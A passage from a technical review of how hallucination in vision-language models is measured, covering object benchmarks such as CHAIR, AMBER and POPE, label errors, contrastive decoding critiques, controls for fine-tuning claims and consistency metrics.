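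Length alone explains part of the effect. Suppose each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being invented. A caption with three objects then has a 14% chance of containing an invention (1 − 0.95³), and one with ten has a 40% chance. CHAIR-s nearly triples, although the model is just as accurate about each object. A method can lower the score by shortening descriptions, which is why *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1 beside both forms of CHAIR.

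Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, addressed this by also measuring object coverage. They labelled 1,004 images with the visible objects, including background such as floors, and with absent objects that a model would be likely to imagine. For each description, AMBER calculates four numbers:

- CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are invented.
- Cover is the share of the labelled objects that the description mentions.
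- Hal is 1 if the description invents anything and 0 otherwise.
- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that are on the list of likely inventions.

If an image has eight labelled objects and a description mentions four of them plus one likely invention, CHAIR is 20%, Cover is 50%, Hal is 1 and Cog is 20%. Results for two 2023 models show why one metric isn't enough. GPT-4V had a slightly lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) and covered far more of each scene (67.1% against 49.4%). But a larger share of its descriptions contained an invention (30.7% against 23.6%), as expected from a model that mentions more objects.

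AMBER also has yes/no questions about objects, attributes and whether two objects touch. It calculates precision and recall for the "no" answers, whereas POPE calculates them for "yes". mPLUG-Owl, which says "yes" to nearly everything, scored an F1 of 67% on adversarial POPE and 19% on AMBER. The reversal instead rewards a bias toward "no", because AMBER's questions about existence concern only absent objects, and a model that always said "no" would get them all right. The combined AMBER Score, ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1), omits Cover, so a developer who quotes only that score leaves out the test's main advantage.

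Researchers disagree about whether yes/no answers predict what a model will write in a description. Li, Du and colleagues found that they do. InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged only about eight words, which left little room for contradictions. In AMBER's tests, by contrast, InstructBLIP beat CogVLM on the yes/no questions (F1 of 81.7% against 72.3%) but invented a larger share of the objects in its descriptions (8.8% against 5.6%), so claims about descriptions need to be tested on descriptions.

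### Open questions and edited pictures

Neither kind of object test resembles an ordinary conversation. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions. They fall into eight types, including counting, comparison and questions about things that aren't there, such as the gender of the person riding a motorcycle that has no rider. The team chose questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the image, using a list of the image's contents and an answer written by a person.

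The test's average rating can rise without its hallucination rate falling. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), preference training raised the average rating of LLaVA-OneVision 7B from 3.22 to 4.08, but its hallucination rate stayed at 38.54% (37 of 96 answers). Sun and colleagues themselves warn that short or evasive answers can score well. The judge is another weak point. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that its researchers disagreed with about 20% of the scores they checked, and it introduces a version of the test whose judge sees the image.

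HallusionBench tests whether a model follows a picture that contradicts what it expects. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, collected 165 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions, and edited them to make 181 more. In one edited picture of Peking duck, the logo reads "Guangxi" instead of "Beijing", and both GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 still connected the dish with Beijing. The 1,129 yes/no questions give three kinds of accuracy:

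- All-question accuracy is the share of individual answers that are right.
- Figure accuracy is the share of images for which the model gets every question right.
- Question-pair accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right for every version of the image.

If an edit to an image changes the right answer from "yes" to "no", a model that answers "yes" both times gets half the answers right but fails the pair. GPT-4V had the best question-pair accuracy in the original study, 31.42%, and the other 14 entries were below 16%. Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time, so those 14 did worse than chance, probably because they tended to repeat the same answer. The benchmark also reports the difference between how often a model answers "yes" and how often "yes" is correct.

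### When the labels are wrong

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked POPE's labels by having two people relabel its 500 MSCOCO images and agree on each answer. They marked a question as ambiguous if it depended on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
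| "No", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all three | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels were usually for objects that are easy to miss, like a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Such errors are rarer in the random version, where the absent object usually wouldn't fit the scene.

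Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. The table shows results for two of these models, with counts averaged over the three versions of POPE.

| Model and labels | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, original | 1,402 | 216.7 | 98 | 89.9% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B, corrected | 1,167.7 | 214.7 | 12 | 91.2% | 10 |
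| Ovis2-4B, original | 1,294 | 86 | 206 | 89.9% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B, corrected | 1,123.7 | 84 | 56 | 94.1% | 1 |

For InternVL on the original labels, F1 calculated from the average counts is 2 × 1,402 ÷ (2 × 1,402 + 216.7 + 98), or 89.9%. Neuhaus and Hein give 90.1% because they calculate F1 for each version and then average. Their method put InternVL first. If they had used the average counts, Ovis2-8B would have led with 90.0% even before any relabelling.

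The correction helped Ovis2-4B more than InternVL because Ovis2-4B answers "yes" less often (46% of the time on the original labels, against 54%). When a scooter is wrongly labeled a motorcycle, a model that readily answers "yes" is marked correct, while a more careful model's "no" counts as a false negative. Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous questions removed 150 of Ovis2-4B's 206 false negatives, whereas InternVL had only 98 to begin with.

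The number of false positives hardly changed for either model. On both sets of labels, InternVL claimed to see absent objects about two and a half times as often as Ovis2-4B. This difference was already visible in the original counts, but F1 obscured it by combining false positives with false negatives, many of which were errors in the labels.

RePOPE corrects the labels for only the MSCOCO images. The full POPE has 27,000 questions from three collections, and *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses the corrected labels for MSCOCO alone. An average over all three collections therefore includes labels that nobody has rechecked in this way.

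### Saturation and harder tests

A benchmark is saturated when many models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Wrong labels lower that maximum. A model that identified every object correctly would disagree with about 140 of POPE's "yes" labels and, on average, 25 of its "no" labels. Even if it matched the label on every ambiguous question, its F1 would be only about 94%. The limit is about 95% on the random version, where InternVL2.5-26B scored 94.7%. Fine-tuning that model to gain another point on the original labels would probably teach it to repeat MSCOCO's labeling errors.

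Correcting the labels raises the limit on scores but doesn't make the questions harder. Many models still answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly, and on the random version the top six models score within about one point of each other.

Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder negatives from *DASH* (2025), which automatically searches billions of web images for ones where a model reports an object that isn't there. It then groups similar images to show which kinds of scene cause the error. *FREAK* (2026) uses generated and edited images that break common sense only in small details. It found that current models still do worse than people on such details, though the set is fairly small because people checked every item.

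*KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model rejects a false premise. The benchmark, released in August, has 1,800 images with eight questions each. Four are ordinary questions about the main subject, its attributes, its relation to other things and facts about it from Wikipedia, and each is paired with a misleading question. For a photograph of a black piano, the pair might be "What colour is the piano?" and "What shade of red is the piano?" The correct response to the second is that the piano isn't red.

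The benchmark summarises the difference as a Hallucination Proneness Score, or HPS:

HPS = (1 − accuracy on misleading questions ÷ accuracy on ordinary questions) × 100%

| Model | Ordinary | Misleading | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2% | 41.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.9% | 56.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% | 30.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
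| InternVL3.5-8B | 54.1% | 33.3% | 38.4% |

All 14 models did worse on the misleading questions. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged higher than the older GPT-5.2 on ordinary questions but scored almost 10 points lower on misleading ones, a decline that the ordinary average alone would not have shown. Misleading questions about facts were the hardest, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 11.9% of them right.

HPS shouldn't be used alone, because it is a ratio. InternVL3.5-8B has a better HPS than Gemini, although Gemini was more accurate on both kinds of question. A developer could improve a model's HPS by making it worse at ordinary questions. Li, Tan and colleagues advise reporting the accuracy on each kind of question alongside HPS. They also warn against reading much into small differences, since a language model graded the answers to most of the misleading questions and people disagreed with 5.7% of the verdicts they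 checked.

### Tests that adapt to the model

Models can eventually score so high on any fixed set of questions that it no longer distinguishes between them. To address this, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) borrows fuzzing from software testing, where testers feed a program many altered inputs to find the ones that break it. The paper starts with UniHall, a set of 2,170 questions about objects, knowledge and instructions, and alters them in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. The alterations might add irrelevant sentences to the text, cite an expert who supports the wrong answer, add stickers to the image's background, or supply several degraded copies of the image.

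Trying every combination would take too long, so a program searches for those that cause hallucination. It builds a pool of combinations (1,024 by default), tries each on a few questions, then mostly repeats those that caused the most hallucination, while occasionally testing others. It searches separately for each type of question, since a combination that causes errors about colours may not cause errors about references.

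Before any alterations, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 26.0%, 25.8% and 27.7% of the UniHall questions, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on about 32%. The rates varied widely by question type. GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 14.5% of questions about whether objects exist but on 85.5% of questions it should have declined, such as one asking for the last digit of pi. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, did better than GPT-5.2 on the existence of objects, at 9.5%, but its overall rate was higher, at 29.8%. Testing only the existence of objects would therefore have reversed the overall ranking of these two models.

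Adaptive testing raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 29.8% to 36.5%, and for GPT-5.2 from 28.2% (27.7% in the main results) to 34.2%. Some weaknesses therefore don't show up with the unaltered questions, but the higher rates don't measure how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because the program looks for failures. The altered prompts were also about 17 times as long on average, so some of the extra errors may come from their length.

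As with B-Clean, a tester comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should run the search against both versions, then test each version on the questions from both searches. Otherwise the fine-tuned model may score better just because its weaknesses differ from the original's.

### Choosing a test for the claim

The tests measure different enough things that the wording of the claim should decide which to use.

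| Claim about the fine-tuned model | Test | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| It is less likely to say that absent objects are present | POPE with corrected labels, adversarial version; DASH images if scores are near the limit | False positives and yes-rate, as well as F1 |
| It invents fewer objects in descriptions | CHAIR or AMBER, with the same prompt for both models | Cover and length of description |
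| It gets attributes and relations right | AMBER's yes/no questions | Accuracy on all questions, as well as F1 on the "no" answers |
| It hallucinates less in open answers | MMHal-Bench | Hallucination rate as well as average rating |
| It follows the picture against expectation | HallusionBench | Question-pair accuracy |
| It rejects false premises | KnowHal | Accuracy on ordinary and misleading questions |
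| It holds up under distracting or misleading inputs | Adaptive testing | Results on the unaltered questions, and which models guided the search |

A narrower claim, such as one about supermarket receipts, needs its own questions, but the developer can borrow these designs. For each receipt, the developer could ask for the price of an item on it and of a similar item that the customer didn't buy. The developer could also ask for the total, then change the printed total in a copy of the image and check that the model's answer changes too.

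## Telling better use of the image from saying less

A model's hallucination score can improve even if it reads images no better than before, simply because it mentions less. Suppose a photograph shows 12 objects, and a model describes it before and after fine-tuning:

| | Objects named | Real | Invented | CHAIR-i | Object coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 67% | 73% |
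| After | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 33% | 50% |

The second caption mentions only objects that are in the image, so its CHAIR score is perfect. But it omits eight of the 12 objects, including at least four that the first caption correctly mentioned. F1, which here combines the share of mentions that are correct with the share of the image's objects that are mentioned, falls from 73% for the first caption to 50% for the second.

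We can think of the model as scoring every possible object for how likely it is to be in the photograph, then mentioning those above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off removes real objects along with invented ones. A model that used the image better would score real objects higher and absent ones lower, so it could leave out invented objects and still mention the real ones. Some users may still want the higher cut-off. An insurer checking a claim, for example, might prefer four certain objects to ten doubtful ones. But a blind person asking what is in a room would lose half of the useful description.

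Changing the prompt or training the model can move the cut-off. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned InstructBLIP by reinforcement learning, once rewarding a low CHAIR-i and once rewarding a high F1.

| Reward | CHAIR-i | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.1% | 71.3% |
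| Low CHAIR-i | 6.3% | 20.6% |
| High F1 | 6.8% | 70.2% |

The model that leaves out four fifths of the objects would rank first if models were judged on CHAIR-i alone. The F1 reward removed almost as many invented objects and lowered coverage by about one point. Nguyen and colleagues trained each version only once. The reward also used the same kind of object labels as the test, so the result may not carry over to objects outside MSCOCO's 80 categories.

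Comparing the two forms of CHAIR catches the most obvious cases of a model scoring better by saying less. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested VTI, a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. VTI cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions containing an invented object from 53% to 36%, but the captions also shrank from 96 words to 78, and the share of invented objects among all those mentioned (CHAIR-i) stayed about the same (15.3% before, 15.6% after). A fall in CHAIR-i is better evidence that a model is using the image better, but it isn't proof, because a model that has only become more cautious drops its most doubtful objects first, which can also lower CHAIR-i.

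### Six methods that need no training

VTI is an inference-time method, which changes how a trained model produces answers without training it further. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six other inference-time methods on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, all with about 7 billion parameters. VCD and M3ID contrast the model's normal output with its output when the image is degraded or missing. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention, which is how much weight it gives to each part of its input. CEI and AFTER modify the model's internal activity.

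The team measured hallucination and coverage on the same descriptions. Some of the CHAIR results were:

| Model and method | CHAIR-s | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, unmodified | 33.0% | 64.7% |
| with CAAC | 30.0% | 64.8% |
| with AGLA | 29.6% | 59.4% |
| with VCD | 42.6% | 69.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, unmodified | 46.6% | 79.6% |
| with CAAC | 38.2% | 74.4% |
| with CEI | 31.0% | 68.6% |
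| with VCD | 53.8% | 80.0% |

Hallucination and coverage mostly rose and fell together. On LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between them was 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Each figure comes from only seven points (the unmodified model and six methods), so the 95% confidence interval for the CHAIR correlation runs from about zero to 0.96. The CHAIR correlations for LLaVA-1.5 (0.90) and InstructBLIP (0.79) strengthen the evidence.

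The trade-off between hallucination and coverage is common but not inevitable. CAAC and CEI, both of which Fazli helped to develop, lowered CHAIR-s on LLaVA-NeXT with almost no loss of coverage, though both lost coverage on the other two models. On AMBER, AFTER reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing hallucinations from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%.

To see whether the methods improved image use more broadly, the team tested the models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen because answering them requires the image. No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models. On fine-grained perception, only two of the 18 results were gains of more than one point. AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's score in mathematics by 6.4 points but lowered it in science and technology by 10.4.

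However, MMStar is a weak test for these models. The unmodified models scored only 32–34%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Each category has 250 questions, so a change of a few points may be chance. The result shows no sign of a general improvement, but it is not strong evidence of harm.

The comparison also wasn't equally fair to every method. Fazli and colleagues ran the unmodified models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, but left AGLA on its default, sampling, which picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability. With this setup, AGLA raised CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5 from 46.6% to 55.2%. When Alvi and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, AGLA lowered CHAIR-s from 53.0% to 50.5%.

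All three models are old, and the study didn't include any fine-tuning, so it can't show whether fine-tuned models make the same trade.

### How contrastive decoding should work

VCD, short for visual contrastive decoding, is a good case for studying misleading gains, because two teams have looked in detail at where its gains come from. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. VCD runs the model twice, once with the real image V and once with a noisy copy V′, and combines the scores:

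new score = (1 + α) × score with V − α × score with V′

The number α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. *MAD* (2026), which proposes a related method, explains that a word that depends on the image should score much lower when the image is degraded, while a word that comes from language habits should score about the same.

Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a table and no fork. The model gives "cup" a score of 5 with the real image and 2 with the noisy one, and gives "fork" 5.5 with both. Without the correction, it would write "fork". With α = 1, "cup" gets 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 and "fork" gets 2 × 5.5 − 5.5 = 5.5, so it writes "cup".

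Subtraction can also give a nonsensical token too high a score. If "Tuesday" scored −3 with the real image and −15 with the noisy one, its new score would be 9, and it would rank above "cup". To prevent this, contrastive decoding adds a plausibility constraint, which excludes any token whose probability with the real image is less than β times that of the most probable token. VCD normally sets β to 0.1.

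Of the other versions, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) degrades the prompt by adding a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) degrades the visual input by keeping only the image tokens that seem least important.

### Reproducing the gains on yes/no questions

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that contrastive decoding mainly made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" more often, whether or not the object was there. The method is meant to produce more "no" answers about absent objects. On POPE's random questions about MSCOCO photographs, the model answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time, although "yes" was correct for half the questions. VCD, a form of contrastive decoding, raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA images, the model already answered "yes" too often. VCD raised its yes-rate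 from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

With noise added to the MSCOCO photographs, the model answered "yes" only 28.2% of the time. Its scores for the noisy images therefore lean towards "no", and subtracting them pushes the final answer towards "yes".

Yin and colleagues then built two methods that could not reduce hallucination. One added an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the same random MSCOCO questions, the added instruction reached 87.6%, close to SID's 87.9%, and the second method reached 89.6%, a point above VCD.

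The plausibility constraint produces a different kind of spurious gain when the model samples its answers. In one example, the model is asked about an absent mobile phone and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "no", but sampling answers "yes" 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the constraint excludes every answer below 9.12%, including "yes", so sampling always answers "no", just as greedy decoding does.

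They tested this by applying the constraint without the subtraction. On GQA questions, the constraint alone accounted for 1.6 of the 2.8 points that VCD added over sampling for LLaVA-1.5 in the random version, and for nearly all of the smaller gains in the popular and adversarial versions.

### Looking for the correction inside the model

While Yin and colleagues examined answers, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured the correction that contrastive decoding applies. Among LLaVA-1.5's "yes" answers to 9,000 POPE questions, they compared the roughly 260 hallucinations with the 3,453 correct answers. A useful correction would push the hallucinations away from "yes" more than it pushes the correct answers.

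If one picks a hallucination and a correct answer at random, VCD's correction is less favourable to the hallucination 52.3% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The figures for ICD and SID are 63.9% and 69.1%, so their corrections are at least somewhat related to hallucination. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes". ICD's push was too weak to change many answers, and SID pushed both hallucinations and correct answers towards "yes", though it pushed the hallucinations less.

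An insensitive test could also have produced this result. To check, the researchers built an artificial correction that targeted likely hallucinations, and their test detected it about 88% of the time. The test could also detect a targeted effect 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' actual corrections.

They then replaced the correction with one constant for every question, regardless of the image. The best constant, which favoured "yes", raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, while VCD scored 85.0% and SID 85.9%. Choosing the constant on the test questions slightly inflates its score. A stricter comparison avoided this choice by replacing VCD's varying correction with its own average. This raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%, so the part of the correction that varied with the image was making the answers worse.

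For descriptions, Bendre and colleagues tested two newer models as well. The figures are CHAIR-s, so lower is better:

| How the model chose its words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

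VCD includes the same constraint, so adding the subtraction undid most or all of the constraint's benefit. On LLaVA-1.5, the researchers also replaced the correction with random noise that had the same average and spread. CHAIR-s was 51.4% with the noise and 57.2% with VCD. For SID, the noise did about as well as the real correction (51.5% against 51.8%).

These CHAIR comparisons don't include coverage figures, which matters because VCD can make descriptions fuller. In Fazli and colleagues' results, VCD raised LLaVA-NeXT's coverage by 5.2 points, so some of the additional invented objects may result from mentioning more objects overall. That explanation is weaker for LLaVA-1.5, where coverage rose by only 0.4 points and CHAIR-s rose by 7.2.

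### What defenders report

Researchers are still working on contrastive decoding. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), an August survey of decoding methods, describes it as effective against object hallucination. *CRoPS* (2026) reports significant gains on several benchmarks from a newer version, which took 652 seconds, compared with 215 for ordinary sampling. An improvement over sampling would not answer the critics, because greedy decoding also improves on sampling and doesn't need a second run of the model.

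Compared with greedy decoding, VCD makes little difference to LLaVA-1.5. Alvi and colleagues found that CHAIR-s fell from 53.0% to 51.5% but CHAIR-i rose from 15.3% to 15.9%. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) found no consistent gain at three length limits.

The better defence of inference-time methods comes from one that isn't contrastive. Xie, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*, look for parts of the image that the model attends to strongly in some layers but not in the layers just before. They treat these parts as relevant evidence and increase the model's attention to them as it writes. With greedy decoding throughout, the method lowered CHAIR-s on several recent models without shortening descriptions much:

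| Model | CHAIR-s before | CHAIR-s after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.6% | 45.2% | −2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.1% | 50.6% | −3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 26.2% | 17.6% | −6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 21.2% | 16.8% | +4% |

Descriptions of similar length can differ in coverage, as the paper's comparison with a rival method, VHR, shows. On LLaVA-1.5, the two methods had similar CHAIR-s scores (32.6% for the paper's method, 34.5% for VHR) and almost identical description lengths. In a separate test of detailed descriptions, the coverage score was 33.3 for the unmodified model, 34.8 with the paper's method and only 25.8 with VHR. This is good evidence that the paper's method did more than make LLaVA-1.5 cautious. For the newer models, the paper reports length but not coverage, so that evidence is promising but incomplete.

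### Controls for a fine-tuned model

Most of these checks work equally well on fine-tuning. Each one gives the original model an easy advantage that doesn't depend on reading the image, then tests whether the fine-tuned model still does better.

| Cheap explanation for the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| The model has become readier to say "no", or "yes" | Shift every answer of the original model by the same constant |
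| The model chooses its words less randomly | Run both models with greedy decoding |
| The descriptions are shorter | Compare descriptions of equal length |
| Any change of this size would have helped | Make a random change of the same size |
| The model mentions fewer real things | Measure coverage on the same descriptions |

For yes/no questions, the tester records how much higher the original model scores "yes" than "no" on each question. Adding the same constant to every difference changes how readily the model says "yes". In the contrastive decoding studies, the useful shift was towards "yes", but fine-tuning against hallucination may well push a model towards "no". The tester should therefore use a separate set of questions to find the constant that gives the original model the same yes-rate as the fine-tuned one. If the two models are then equally accurate, fine-tuning has only changed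 how readily the model says "yes".

Yin and colleagues also recommend reporting how many right answers a method turns into wrong ones, which the net gain hides.

Two models with the same maximum length can still write descriptions of different lengths. Sandhu and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a penalty on naming objects when the model pays little attention to the image. With a limit of 64 tokens, their model's captions averaged 28 words and the original's about 50. The training targets were short captions written by people, so the model had also learned to be brief. Sandhu and colleagues report that object coverage fell from 78% to 70% in the main test.

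Adding noise to a model's scores serves as a placebo for a decoding method, and Sandhu and colleagues devised a placebo for fine-tuning. Their tests had linked hallucination to 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the model draws on, and they trained LoRA adapters on those heads. For the placebo, they repeated the training on 32 randomly chosen heads from the same layers. On 200 images, CHAIR-s was 10% with the selected heads and 40% with the random ones, which was no better than the original model. So the improvement depended on which heads were trained, and not only on training an adapter of that size. The placebo can't show whether training the selected heads improved the model's use of the image or just made it more cautious.

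A placebo should also match how often a method intervenes. Alvi and colleagues' method adjusts LLaVA-1.5's internal activity more readily when the model is uncertain about the next word. It lowered CHAIR-s to 29.0%, compared with 32.0% for a version that ignored uncertainty, but it also intervened nearly three times as often. When they made the version that ignored uncertainty intervene equally often, its CHAIR-s fell to 30.5%, so half of the three-point advantage came from intervening more. They give no confidence intervals, and the remaining 1.5 points could be chance.

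The most informative control for descriptions is to ask the original model to say less. In the example with 12 objects, the fine-tuned model named four real objects and invented none. Suppose the original model, told to mention only what it is sure of, names five real objects and invents none. It covers 42% of the scene against the fine-tuned model's 33%, so the developer could have got a better result by changing the prompt. If it instead names four objects, one of them invented, fine-tuning has achieved something this prompt could not. Running several prompts, from brief to detailed, on many images shows how much coverage the original model loses for each reduction in hallucination. The fine-tuned model has improved on that trade-off if it covers more at the same hallucination rate.

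## Measuring consistency across repeats, rewordings and altered images

A model can score well on all the tests described so far and still give different readings of the same gas meter when a user asks twice. A tester can check for this inconsistency by running the same input several times, rewording the question, and altering the image in ways that should or should not change the answer.

### Running the same input several times

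The tester keeps the image, question and settings fixed, runs every question several times and records each run as a success or a failure. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a question, three numbers describe the result:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, or p^k.
- Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all questions. A question contributes 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

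pass@k suits work in which somebody checks several attempts and keeps a good one. pass^k suits work in which nobody checks and every run has to be right.

The patterned model from earlier always fails the same 20 of 100 questions, and the erratic one fails any question one time in five. Suppose a third model is always wrong.

| | Patterned | Erratic | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0% |
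| pass@5 | 0.80 | nearly 1.00 | 0 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The always-wrong model is as consistent as the patterned one, so outcome consistency means little unless accuracy stands beside it.

A small number of runs also makes a model look more consistent than it is. With K runs, the measured consistency of a question is too high by 4p(1 − p) ÷ K on average. With five runs of the erratic model, the excess is 0.13, so the tester would measure about 0.49 instead of 0.36. Comparing a fine-tuned model over three runs with the original over ten would therefore favour the fine-tuned one.

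Outcome consistency also doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match. A model that gives five different wrong readings of a meter scores 1.00, the same as one that gives the same wrong reading five times. The user would notice the changing readings but probably not the repeated error, so the tester should also record how often the answers themselves agree.

### What temperature zero leaves in and what it hides

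Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its tokens. At zero, decoding is greedy, so repeated runs should be identical. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed, but their runs still differed.

The remaining variation comes from the hardware. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

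Testers who run an open model themselves can remove this variation. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) processed one input at a time, with greedy decoding, fixed random seeds and a repeatable order of calculations. When they repeated one complete experiment, all 1,040 outputs matched those from the first run exactly.

That set-up helps isolate the effect of an altered image, but it hides variation that users will see if their application samples its answers. Rabanser and colleagues warn that testing at temperature zero may overstate reliability for models that are most accurate at a higher temperature. A test of repeatability should use the same settings as the finished product.

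The product around the model also affects consistency. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) repeated identical text prompts from BBQ, a test of social bias. Without web search, answers were inconsistent on 14.7% of questions in the chat app and 13.1% through the programming interface. Search raised both figures by about six percentage points. On a second benchmark, also without search, the figures were 12.3% in the app and 6.4% through the interface. Across all conditions, however, the difference between app and interface was not statistically significant.

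### Asking the same question in other words

For the second test, the tester writes several versions of each question, checks that they mean the same, and runs them all with the same image. Rabanser and colleagues summarise the result as prompt robustness:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded questions ÷ accuracy on original questions, capped at 1

A model that gets 80 questions right in the original wording and 72 in the new one has a ratio of 72/80, or 0.90. But if rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the ratio is 1.00 even though 20 answers have changed. The tester therefore also needs the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change.

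Checking the rewordings is the hardest part. "Is there a fracture?" and "Is the bone free of fractures?" ask about the same thing but have opposite answers, so a model that correctly switches from "yes" to "no" would count as inconsistent. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used GPT-4 to reword questions about chest X-rays, then used GPT-5-mini to keep only rewordings that would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. On a sample of 500 pairs, a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with 91.6% of the verdicts. The disputed 8.4% matters when flip rates are low, because a few bad rewordings could account for a small difference between two models.

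Across the 92,856 remaining rewordings, flip rates ranged from 3% for a fine-tuned version of Google's MedGemma-4B to 37% for RadFM, another medical model. Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6–8% of answers. Asking about presence differently, as in "Is there any sign of…" instead of "Is there…", changed 25–35%.

A low flip rate can also mean that a model ignores the picture. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with plain grey images, and separately with other patients' X-rays, and recorded how the answers changed:

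| Model | Flip rate when reworded | Same answer with a grey image | Answer changed with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent of the three models under rewording and relied least on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between consistency and use of the image, but CheXagent doesn't fit it well, because it changed its answers more often than MedGemma-4B and also used the image less.

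### Steady accuracy, unsteady answers

Different versions of a prompt can give similar accuracy on a benchmark but different answers to individual questions, which Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call prompt multiplicity in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They tested 16 text-only models on eight benchmarks. On Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they varied the prompts only by shuffling the answer options, which cannot change a question's meaning.

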